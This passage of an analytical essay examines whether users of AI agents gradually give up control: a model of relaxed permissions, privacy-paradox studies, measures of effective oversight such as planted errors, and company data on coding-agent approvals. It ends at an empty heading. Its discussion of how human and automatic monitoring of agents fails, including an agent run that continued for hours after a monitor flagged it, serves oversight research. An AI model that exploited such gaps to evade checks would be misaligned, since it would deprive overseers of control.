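
So far, the evidence that one step causes the next is modest and comes mainly from studies of requests for help. But even if the steps don't influence each other, control can decline gradually if people relax permissions from time to time and seldom restore them.

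A simple model makes this clear. Suppose an agent has many permissions, each either guarded, meaning that it must ask, or relaxed. Every week the user relaxes a share *g* of the permissions that are still guarded and restores a share *r* of those already relaxed. If *x* is the relaxed share this week, next week's share is:

*x* + *g*(1 − *x*) − *rx*

At first nearly everything is guarded, so there is plenty to relax and little to restore. As the relaxed share grows, fewer permissions remain to relax and more are available to restore. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, that is, when *g*(1 − *x*) = *rx*. Solving for *x* gives the long-run relaxed share:

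*g* / (*g* + *r*)

With *g* at 0.05 and *r* at 0.005, the user relaxes 5% of the guarded permissions each week and restores 0.5% of the relaxed ones. In the long run, 91% of all permissions are relaxed. The table starts with every permission guarded, and also shows the results if the user relaxes permissions half as often or restores them ten times as often. The rates are illustrative, not measured.

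| Weekly rates | Relaxed after 12 weeks | Relaxed after a year | Relaxed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.05, *r* = 0.005 | 45% | 86% | 91% |
| *g* = 0.025, *r* = 0.005 | 26% | 66% | 83% |
| *g* = 0.05, *r* = 0.05 | 36% | 50% | 50% |

Relaxing permissions half as often mostly delays the buildup of relaxed permissions. After 12 weeks it leaves the user with fewer relaxed permissions than frequent restoring does, but after about half a year it leaves them with more. A user who never restored any permissions would eventually relax all of them, however slowly.

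The comparison in the table is a little unfair, because it halves *g* but multiplies *r* by ten. The long-run result depends only on the ratio between them, so doubling *r* to 0.01 gives 83%, the same as halving *g*, and raising *r* tenfold gives 50%, the same as cutting *g* to a tenth. The reversal rate matters so much because it probably starts out very low and may be easier to change. At *r* = 0.005, a relaxed permission stays relaxed for 200 weeks on average, or almost four years. At 0.05, it lasts 20 weeks. Reducing *g* enough to get the same long-run result would keep a permission guarded for 200 weeks on average, with the agent asking every time it came up. Few people would put up with that, whereas granting the permission again every 20 weeks or so is much less trouble.

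In the model, momentum would make the relaxed share grow much faster, but it would change the long-run share substantially only if users often restored permissions. Suppose the foot-in-the-door effect doubled *g* to 0.10 throughout. With *r* still at 0.005, the relaxed share would reach 70% after 12 weeks instead of 45%, but in the long run it would rise only from 91% to 95%. With *r* at 0.05, the same doubling would raise the long-run share from 50% to 67%.

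A reversal rate of 0.005 a week, at which users tighten about 23% of their relaxed permissions again within a year, is not implausibly low. In the 21 pension plans, acceptance fell by 16% between the first increase and the second, and by 19% between the second and the third. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the reversal rate because they are net changes, which don't show how many people left and rejoined. But if savers drop out at roughly that rate when a default costs them money, users of an agent could well be slower to withdraw permissions that save them time.

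Real rates would vary, although the model assumes they are constant. A user might restore a dozen permissions on the day an agent deletes the wrong folder and none in the following year. A vendor can relax many permissions at once by changing a default. Starting afresh can also restore them. American employees who change jobs usually start again at the lowest contribution rate, and a developer who starts a new project in Claude Code leaves the old project's "don't ask again" rules behind. Frequent fresh starts would act like a higher *r*, even for someone who never opens the settings.

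An average can also hide differences between users. Suppose a third of an agent's users never restore a permission, like the inattentive third in the search-engine experiment, and the rest restore 7.5% a week. The average reversal rate is still 5%, but the long-run share of relaxed permissions is 60% rather than 50%, because the inattentive third end up with all their permissions relaxed and the others with 40%. A product's average could look healthy while many of its users had almost no guarded permissions left.

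Finally, the model counts all permissions equally. The developer's broad `python` rule can matter more than fifty narrow ones, so a user could keep 90% of permissions guarded and still let the agent do almost anything. Conversely, a user who has relaxed 91% of them may still guard the few that matter and be glad to have relaxed the rest.

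## What the privacy paradox shows about control given up gradually

AI agents are too new for anyone to have tracked their users' permissions over many years, but people have been giving personal data to websites and apps in small pieces since the early 2000s. They have done so while telling researchers that they worry about their privacy. Researchers call the gap between this stated concern and what people do to protect themselves the privacy paradox. If users lose control of software through small, careless steps, they have probably already lost control of their data in the same way.

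In *The Sand-Heap Paradox of Privacy and Influence*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi compares the process to an old Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Clicking one link or "liking" one post gives away almost nothing, but internet companies collect the grains, and users see "each grain of information given away, but not the heap". This closely resembles the hypothesis about AI, but Vardi's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether people would object to the heap if they saw it.

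### How researchers measure the gap

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) argues that there is no real paradox, but he reviews the experiments that made people believe in one. In one experiment, nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, people could buy from two shops that differed only in price and in how sensitive their questions were. They tended to choose the cheaper shop even if it asked more sensitive questions, and they had no preference when the prices were equal.

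In one experiment on how people price their data, participants wanted over five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is usually about three. How much people seem to value privacy therefore depends heavily on whether they start out with it, as one would expect if they judge gains and losses from the default.

*A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a correlation of −0.13 between concern about online privacy and sharing personal information. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. A later meta-analysis, by Yu and colleagues in 2020, found −0.06. People who worry more do share less, but squaring these numbers shows that concern accounts for less than 2% of the differences in how much people share.

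Researchers disagree about whether such a weak link counts as a paradox. Yu and colleagues said it did, but Dienlin and Sun reply in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* that this conclusion rests on faulty logic and some implausible results. Part of the dispute is about what "paradox" means. A correlation of −0.13 refutes the claim that concern makes no difference, yet most worried people could still be sharing a great deal. Many studies that found no link were too small to detect one this weak reliably, which takes about 760 people. The median study in the first meta-analysis had 300.

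### Small rewards and small obstacles at MIT

In 2014 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched a project to get its undergraduates to experiment with the digital currency Bitcoin. The project offered thousands of students a digital wallet, a program for holding and spending the currency. The wallets differed in how much they exposed a student's transactions to companies, the government or the public. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) used the launch to compare what students said about privacy with what they chose.

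The researchers varied three small things. When they offered a small incentive, far fewer students protected their friends' privacy. Shuffling the order of the featured wallets, so that a particular kind might take slightly more effort to find, changed which wallets students adopted, often to ones that sharply contradicted their stated preferences. Reassuring information that was irrelevant to the choice made students more willing to give up private data. More information about the privacy trade-offs did not make them any more likely to follow their stated preferences.

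The most telling result is that the order in which the wallets were listed affected students' choices, since that order has no bearing on anyone's opinion of government surveillance. Students who gave up some privacy for a reward may have thought it a good trade, particularly since their friends were the ones affected. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

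Some of these students may have cared little which wallet they used, like the many Google users who would switch to Bing for a dollar. The students made these choices while signing up, so the experiment can show that people take individual steps carelessly, but not that they keep giving up more over the following months.

### A fair trade or a misjudged risk

The most charitable explanation of the paradox is the privacy calculus, in which people weigh what they get against what they give up and decide that the trade is worth it. This explains why rewards work, but it has trouble explaining the effect of the order of the wallets. A survey of 1,398 American social media users also produced evidence against it. In *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) expected that people who saw large benefits in sharing would act less on their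 worries. For privacy from companies and other institutions, they instead found that concern and protective behaviour were more closely linked among people who saw more benefit.

People may also misjudge the risk. Economists often blame present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Someone with this bias typically prefers $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefers $150 in 15 months to $100 in three months. The second choice is the first delayed by three months, so the person seems to give in to temptation when money is available immediately.

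Cofone points out that a person who isn't tempted by immediate money, but is unsure of the risk, could make the same choices. Suppose the company that owes the money is equally likely to be sound and never fail, or to be shaky and have a 50% chance of failing every three months. The chance that it will survive a year is ½ + ½ × (½)⁴, or 53%, so the $150 is worth about $80 today and the person sensibly takes the $100. If the $100 is instead due in three months and the $150 in 15, the company has a 75% chance of surviving until the first payment and a 52% chance of surviving until the second. The payments are then worth $75 and about $77, so the person should wait for the $150. The better choice changes because a company that has survived for three months is more likely to be sound, which makes the remaining wait less risky.

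Cofone ran an experiment with 357 Americans to find out which explanation fits privacy. Each could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotional website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher with no publication. They could choose at once, or wait a week and learn more about the website first. All the vouchers arrived at the same time. People who fear temptation should be willing to pay to commit early, and people who are unsure of the risk should be willing to pay to keep their options open.

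| Terms of the offer | Chose privacy at once | Gave up privacy at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for either (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation. Charging for an early choice raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only seven. But only 22% waited when it was free, so the share could not fall much, and people in both groups may simply have chosen the option that left them a dollar better off. In the direct comparison, 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to commit to privacy. That difference is too small to be conclusive, and Cofone acknowledges that the numbers are small.

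In the last row, 35 people gave up their privacy immediately for $6, although they could have had $7 for the same thing by waiting a week to choose. Neither explanation fits this result well, because these people were neither protecting themselves from temptation nor keeping their options open. They may have missed the difference in price, or they may have thought it was worth a dollar not to have to think about the choice again. A developer who picks "don't ask again" may likewise be giving up some control to avoid having to decide again.

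Uncertainty about risk probably affects decisions about AI permissions too. Cofone suggests that people who have shared data without noticing any harm may conclude that there won't be any. But harm from sharing personal data is often slow and hard to trace, so a year without noticeable harm is weak evidence that sharing was safe.

### Habit, resignation and context

If people get used to sharing, those who share more than usual should later worry less about it or come to think better of it. Dienlin and colleagues looked for this effect by surveying a representative sample of 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart, in 2014 and 2015. Sharing more at one point had no detectable effect on concern or attitudes six months later. The average amount of sharing also barely changed, from 2.12 to 2.13 to 2.10 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (daily).

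These results do little to support the idea of a steady slide, but they come from people's own reports about ten kinds of information, such as their name, address and job, so they would not include anything an app collected without people's knowledge. Most respondents had also been online for years by 2014 and may have grown used to sharing long before the first interview.

Concern had no lasting effect either. People who were more worried than usual shared slightly less at the time, with a correlation of −0.10, but not six months later. Dienlin and colleagues cite a similar pattern in search records. Interest in privacy rose after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013, but returned to normal within two weeks. If users of AI agents react to a scare in the same way, they will take back some permissions soon after an incident and then stop.

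Defaults have a clearer effect than habit. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. In the same experiment, hiding an option behind extra clicks moved many people to whatever was easier to reach. Many others dismissed the banner without choosing, so the site's default applied. These users had nominal control, because they could have refused, but it did not affect what happened.

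Another explanation is that people care about privacy but believe protecting it is pointless. Wang and colleagues call this attitude privacy cynicism. They expected it to weaken the link between concern and action, but in their survey, worried people who were cynical were especially likely to act on their worries, both towards other users and towards institutions. A single survey cannot show whether the cynicism or the action came first, and people who work hard to protect their data may become cynical when they discover how little it achieves. Still, the survey does not support the idea that cynicism keeps worried people from acting.

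The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects the paradox altogether. In a 2021 article that Cofone summarises, he argues that it comes from confusing general attitudes with particular decisions. Someone who gives a shop their address has only decided to share that address with that shop, which reveals nothing about how much they value privacy in general.

The German survey supports him. General concern had a correlation of only −0.09 with how much people shared, but their opinion about whether it was sensible to disclose the same ten kinds of information had a correlation of 0.66. According to a review by Peng, Philipp Masur found in 2023 that how researchers ask about concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in results between studies, and that questions closely matched to the behaviour gave stronger and more consistent effects.

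Solove's argument explains away the weak correlations but not the MIT result, in which similar students facing the same decision chose differently because a list was in a different order. Solove's argument also gives another reason not to treat a long list of granted permissions as consent to their combined effect.

Recent meta-analyses are more useful for understanding the effects of privacy concern than for determining whether a paradox exists. Luu and Harrison (2026), in *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, reviewed 305 papers and identified 24 possible causes of concern but only seven consequences. The Benton Institute's *Why We're So Hypocritical About Online Privacy* describes an earlier analysis of 166 studies, in which worried people used fewer online services, chose stronger privacy settings and disclosed less. On social media, however, they were careless despite their concern.

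Wang and colleagues found no such exception, but they asked about protective steps, such as blocking users, rather than about how much people posted. This difference may explain the conflict, since a worried person who trusts a service can tighten every setting and still keep posting. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, which pooled 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents, found that trust was associated with using social media and disclosing information there, while concern and a feeling of control were associated with protecting oneself.

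### What Facebook users did over six years

The best evidence on gradual change comes from *Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012), which followed the Facebook profiles of 5,076 people at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. Most were undergraduates at the start. Each year the researchers used a profile with no friends to record what a stranger in the same university network could see, so they measured what people exposed rather than what they remembered or said.

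For four years these users exposed less and less. In 2005, 86% showed their date of birth to the whole network, and in October 2009 only 22% did. Sharing of every other item the researchers tracked also declined. Graduation doesn't explain the decline, because over 98% of the panel still belonged to the university's network in 2011. The researchers could not always tell whether someone had hidden an item or deleted it, but surveys from the same years suggest that people mostly hid items by changing their privacy settings.

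Then some of the items became more visible again:

| Share of the panel showing the item to the network | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Facebook made two changes between the 2009 and 2010 snapshots. In December 2009 it introduced new privacy settings with a guided setup. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that this setup failed to tell users it would override some of their earlier choices. For example, a friend list that a user had made visible only to friends could become public. In April 2010 Facebook began turning hometowns, schools and interests into links to public pages. The screen introducing the links offered "Link All",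 "Ask Me Later" and a smaller option to pick pages one by one, but it had no button to refuse.

The items that rebounded closely match the ones Facebook converted into links, while dates of birth and political affiliations kept disappearing from view. If users had simply become more relaxed about privacy, these two should have rebounded as well. Stutzman and colleagues conclude that Facebook's changes very probably caused the reversal. By May 2011, the reversal had undone about 30% of the earlier decline for high schools and just over 40% for hometowns and favourite music.

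The four years of decline are evidence against the idea that people drift towards less control whenever a product makes it easy. These users started with profiles that were open by default and closed them item by item. Their later loss of control looks more like the result of a vendor's decision than of a series of careless steps, because it came from two product changes within five months and affected people who had been adjusting their settings for years.

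Few of them seem to have reversed the change. Between November 2010 and May 2011, the share showing their high school or hometown continued to rise. By contrast, most of the people paid to use Bing for two days had gone back to Google within two months. One possible reason for the difference is that people see their search engine every day but seldom see their own profile as a stranger would. Facebook users may also have cared little about who knew their favourite bands, or not wanted to remove the link altogether, which was the only way to stay off a public page. The panel data cannot separate these reasons.

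Meanwhile, the same users were probably telling Facebook itself more than ever. The number of profile fields had more than tripled by 2012, friends could tag one another in photos and places, and the company said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. Apps also collected data, including birthdays, which most of the panel had hidden from strangers on the university's network. According to an analysis cited by Stutzman and colleagues, more than 9,000 popular apps requested 138 million permissions for users' birthdays.

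This part of the story comes closest to Vardi's heap. Users gave away a little with each post or app, and other studies found that users often did not know what the apps collected. Stutzman and colleagues suggest that detailed controls over what other people could see made users feel in charge and drew their attention away from the company and the apps. Their evidence here is indirect, because they could not observe private sharing in their own panel. The case involves many small steps, as the hypothesis requires, but nobody asked these users whether they objected to the total, so we don't know whether they would have refused it.

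### How far the comparison with AI goes

The order of a list, an extra click or a missing refusal button changed what people did about privacy. Vendors of AI products design the same kinds of screens, so these details should affect users' choices there too. Facebook users' selective attention may also carry over. A developer could review every command an agent runs and feel careful while connecting it to more and more accounts. Solove's point applies to surveys about AI. Asking developers whether they worry about agents will probably predict their settings badly, but asking whether an agent should be able to read their saved passwords should predict them better.

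Permissions are easier to take back than data. Once a company has copied a date of birth and passed it on, hiding it on a profile achieves little. Some laws give people a right to have data erased, which Cofone defends as a way to revise a decision once the risks are clearer. But erasure depends on finding everyone who has a copy, whereas withdrawing an agent's permission immediately stops any further use of it. A low reversal rate therefore means something different for permissions than for data. Leaving an old permission in place keeps adding to the risk, while someone who leaves an old profile open may reasonably think the damage is done.

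The contrast is weaker for permissions that involve information, since revoking an agent's access to a mailbox will not bring back a confidential message the agent has already forwarded.

AI agents also act, whereas a website that collects data mostly observes, so agents' mistakes are usually easier to notice. A user whose agent deletes a folder knows that something went wrong and which program did it, but someone who gets a worse insurance offer may never connect it with data they shared years ago. Users of agents therefore get better feedback about risk than users of social media did, and will probably restore permissions more often. But if an agent changes a calculation slightly and the program still runs, the user may learn as little about the risk as they would from a leaked date of birth.

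Relaxing control over an agent also brings larger benefits. Participants in the privacy experiments gave up information for a loyalty card or two extra dollars, and it is hard to believe that many of them weighed the choice carefully. An agent that works without interruption can save hours, so it is more plausible that users who grant it a long list of permissions have made a reasoned trade rather than been careless. But a larger benefit also gives people more reason to put off reviewing those permissions. A developer who saves an hour a day would lose some of that time by tightening the settings, and may prefer not to find out how much risk the current ones carry.

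## How to measure a loss of control

A developer who wanted to measure how much control they had given up would struggle to decide what to count. Coding agents automatically record approvals, rejections, interruptions and saved rules, so companies tend to publish figures about those. Effective control also depends on the errors a user overlooks, which the logs don't record.

### Two reviewers who approve 97% of requests

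The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect and one of the least informative. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Reviewer A rejects 90 of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones. Reviewer B rejects 14 of the dangerous requests and 2.9% of the safe ones. Both approve about 97% of all requests, so their approval rates don't show that A catches far more of the dangerous ones.

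| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 90 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Safe requests rejected | 198 of 9,900 | 287 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 10 | 86 |

The approval rates are almost the same because 99% of the requests are safe. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who approved every request without reading it would approve 100%.

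The detection rate, 90% for A and 14% for B, shows the difference. It has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects, because anyone can detect every danger by refusing everything. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and a standard formula from that field combines the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

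Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A score of 0 means the reviewer rejects safe and dangerous requests equally often. Reviewer A scores 3.3 and reviewer B scores 0.8.

B's detection rate is close to that of the paid testers in Anthropic's trial, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. But Anthropic published no false-alarm rate, so B's 2.9% is an assumption, and real users may be better or worse than B at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. Reviewing a sample of the requests users reject would be an easy partial check, because about one in three of the requests A rejects is dangerous, compared with one in 21 for B.

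The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the user. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode that uses an automatic reviewer, and only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. Suppose a similar automatic reviewer cleared 9,000 of the safe requests in the example and left 1,000 for a person. Reviewer A, judging as before, would now approve 89%, and Reviewer B would approve 96%.

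### Time, interruptions and confidence

Time spent per review is somewhat more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on these tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the gap overstates the difference in review time.

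Review time can also fall for a good reason. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company might have concluded that oversight had got worse if it tracked only review time, or that it had improved if it tracked only confidence.

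Users interrupt agents both to oversee them and out of impatience. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rise in interruptions could therefore mean closer supervision or a worse product.

Users' confidence is a poor measure of how much control they have kept. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix a hidden defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed only one of the two hidden defects rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Participants who generally gave themselves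 high thoroughness ratings did not check more than others.

### Permissions, reversals and defaults

A count of standing permissions, those that stay in force until someone withdraws them, ignores how broad each one is. A better measure would list what the agent can do without asking: which files it can read, which accounts it can use, and which irreversible actions it can take. Such a list shows how much damage is possible but not whether the user has lost control, since someone who delegated knowingly could have an identical one.

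Measuring the reversal rate requires a lot of data. If users withdraw 0.5% of their permissions each week, researchers would have to follow 1,000 permissions for 20 weeks to see about 100 withdrawals. They would also have to distinguish permissions that users withdrew from those that disappeared because a project ended or the vendor reset them.

The share of users on the default is weak evidence of what they want. Researchers can learn more by asking a random group to choose, as in the search-engine experiment. If many more people leave the default in that group than among users who weren't asked, inattention was probably keeping others on it.

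### Planted errors, and work without the system

Planted errors are the most direct test of effective control because the tester knows how many there are to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two American precedents. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. The paper warns that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

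The result also depends on which errors the tester plants, so a detection rate means little without a description of them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% of attempts at the easiest. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of them deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors overall, 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. They also raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings.

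Catching an error also takes several stages, and a test can stop at any of them. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. Measuring only whether people checked would put the rate of oversight at 92%, but oversight worked 39% of the time.

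Testing users without the system shows whether they could still take over. This matters because skill seems to help people catch errors. In the same study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. But an expert who could oversee the agent and still approves everything unread would also do well on this test. Planted errors would show that the expert isn't checking the agent's work.

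### How averages mislead

Even with a good measure, comparing averages over time can mislead researchers when new users join. Suppose 1,000 experienced users let an agent act without approval in 40% of their sessions and 1,000 newer users do so in 20%, close to the shares Anthropic reported for experienced and new users. The average is 30%. Some months later, each of these users' shares has risen by five percentage points, to 45% and 25%, and another 2,000 people have joined at 25%. The average is still 30%, although every original user has given up some control.

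A count of errors caught becomes misleading when the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. If the 100 dangerous requests in the earlier example fell to ten, reviewer A would catch nine instead of 90 while being just as careful. Harder tasks can lower the detection rate itself, because mistakes in them are harder to see. The user then has less effective control, but the cause is the choice of task, which the user may have made knowingly.

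Records of what happens at the prompt also miss oversight by experienced users who now check the finished work instead. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures on how long Claude Code works on its own show only the combined effect of changes in users, tasks and the product.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could recruit people when they first install an agent and follow them for a year, including those who stop using it. Following the same people removes the effect of new users joining.

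An experiment could randomly start some users with manual approval and others in an automatic mode. Because assignment is random, a later difference between the groups would reflect the default rather than the kind of person who chooses it. A third group could be offered, on the first day, all the permissions that a typical user accumulates in a year. If most of them refused, while similar people in the manual group accepted the same permissions one at a time, this would be strong evidence that incremental requests lead users to give up control they would otherwise keep.

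Researchers would also show every user planted errors of the same difficulty at the start, after six months and after a year. Some errors would appear in permission requests and others in finished work, so that people who had moved from approving actions to reviewing results would get credit for what they caught. The errors would have to be harmless, for instance because only the text the user sees was changed. Detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 60% to 50% would take roughly 390 planted errors in each group being compared, which is a large study but feasible for a company with millions of users.

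Users might notice fewer planted errors because the agent had improved and they had sensibly relaxed. To test this, the researchers could keep a random group on an old version of the agent. If attention fell just as much in that group, the agent's improvement could not explain the decline.

Finally, the researchers would ask users what they believe they have permitted, such as whether the agent can read their saved passwords, send messages, or delete files outside the current project. The researchers can check these answers against the settings, which they couldn't do with answers about whether users feel in control. They could then show each user the actual list of permissions and ask which ones they would keep. Because the questions might prompt people to change their settings, half the users should get them only at the end.

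A falling detection rate would suggest erosion of control if people did not know what they had permitted, or wanted to withdraw much of it once they saw it. It would suggest delegation if they knew their settings and wanted to keep them.

### Published instruments

No published instrument does all of this. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI assistants rather than the people who use them. It uses 3,000 messages, selected from a larger set that a language model wrote as imaginary users. The messages are divided among six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Another model scored the replies of 25 assistants, deducting points for listed faults. On leaving decisions to the user, average scores ranged from 18% for xAI's models to 60% for Anthropic's.

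The scoring model agreed moderately with the average human rater (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed with one another less (0.32), which suggests that people differ about what supporting someone's agency means. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a ranking or a target.

Each test is one message and one reply, so the benchmark can't detect a gradual loss of control over months, but it can detect changes between a vendor's models. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, which includes declining to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A user who accepted the newer model would have got a very different assistant without changing any settings.

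*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a different measure, checking real conversations with Claude for signs that they could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Software development accounted for about 40% of use but carried minimal risk on this measure. The developer with the broad `python` rule belongs to that category, so the measure would miss the kind of loss the hypothesis describes.

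Mitchell and colleagues propose signals that come closer to it. They would watch for review times that drop while approvals stay constant, users who disagree with the agent less often as work gets more complex, and users who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They would also check whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. These warnings are worth investigating, but most also have innocent explanations. Asking for information is also weak evidence of good oversight, since many participants in the Python study checked something and still missed the defect. Mitchell and colleagues also propose auditing past decisions, which is better suited to confirming a problem.

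For organisations, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past automatic monitors and human reviewers combined. Testing each layer separately can make oversight look more effective than it is. If a monitor flags 90% of flaws and people recognise half of the flagged ones as real, the two together catch 45%. Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long it takes to respond. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. To test whether people simply approve whatever an agent proposes, they would plant flawed proposals and count how many the people in charge override.

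Regulators may accept weaker evidence of control than experiments provide. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist is easy to complete but mostly establishes nominal control, such as whether a stop button exists and someone is assigned to press it. Experiments can establish effective control, but many organisations lack the expertise to run them.

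### Surveillance and gaming

Measuring how carefully people review an agent's work requires monitoring them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that their signals are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. With consumer products, the vendor would do the monitoring, and it also has a commercial interest in how much freedom users give the agent.

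Chance variation in individual scores is a reason for employers not to use such data to judge individuals. Someone who catches half of all errors on average could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70% on a test with 20 planted errors. Group averages are far more reliable and reveal less about any one person. The most intrusive measures may also be the least useful. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing signals with a watch, and neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

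Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An employee who knows that the company tracks review time can leave a request open without reading it. An employee under pressure to approve fewer requests can reject a random 10% of them. This would lower their approval rate to 90% but catch only 10% of the dangerous requests, fewer than reviewer B.

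Results from planted errors are harder to fake, especially if the tester also counts false alarms, but colleagues can warn one another about the errors. The organisation running the test can cheat more easily than the people taking it. A vendor could plant obvious errors to make its users look in control, or subtle ones to justify replacing those users with an automatic reviewer. An outside tester who chose the errors and published examples would make both kinds of cheating harder.

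## How users of coding agents stopped approving each action

Coding agents are the best-measured case of people giving an AI system more freedom over time. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon published figures on how people use their agents' permission settings. Nearly all of these figures come from companies describing their own products, so it matters what each company counted.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

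In a February 2026 study, Anthropic compared new and experienced users among people who had signed up for Claude Code since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out were very heavy users, having averaged about five sessions a day.

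Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic sees the two trends together as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work.

That may well be right, but the two averages could describe different people, since the extra interruptions could come from experienced users who still approve by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. But the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and many turns presumably contain nothing worth stopping.

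Developers also interrupt mostly for reasons that have little to do with safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked why they step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users who interrupt more with practice may therefore have got better at steering the agent towards the program they want without getting better at stopping destructive commands.

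The February study also found less human involvement in harder tasks. Anthropic had Claude judge a sample of actions by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. This is unsurprising, since approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, but mistakes in complex work are also harder to see. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

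The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also played a part. The smooth rise doesn't show whether users were sensibly extending trust or giving up oversight without deciding to.

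### Standing permissions

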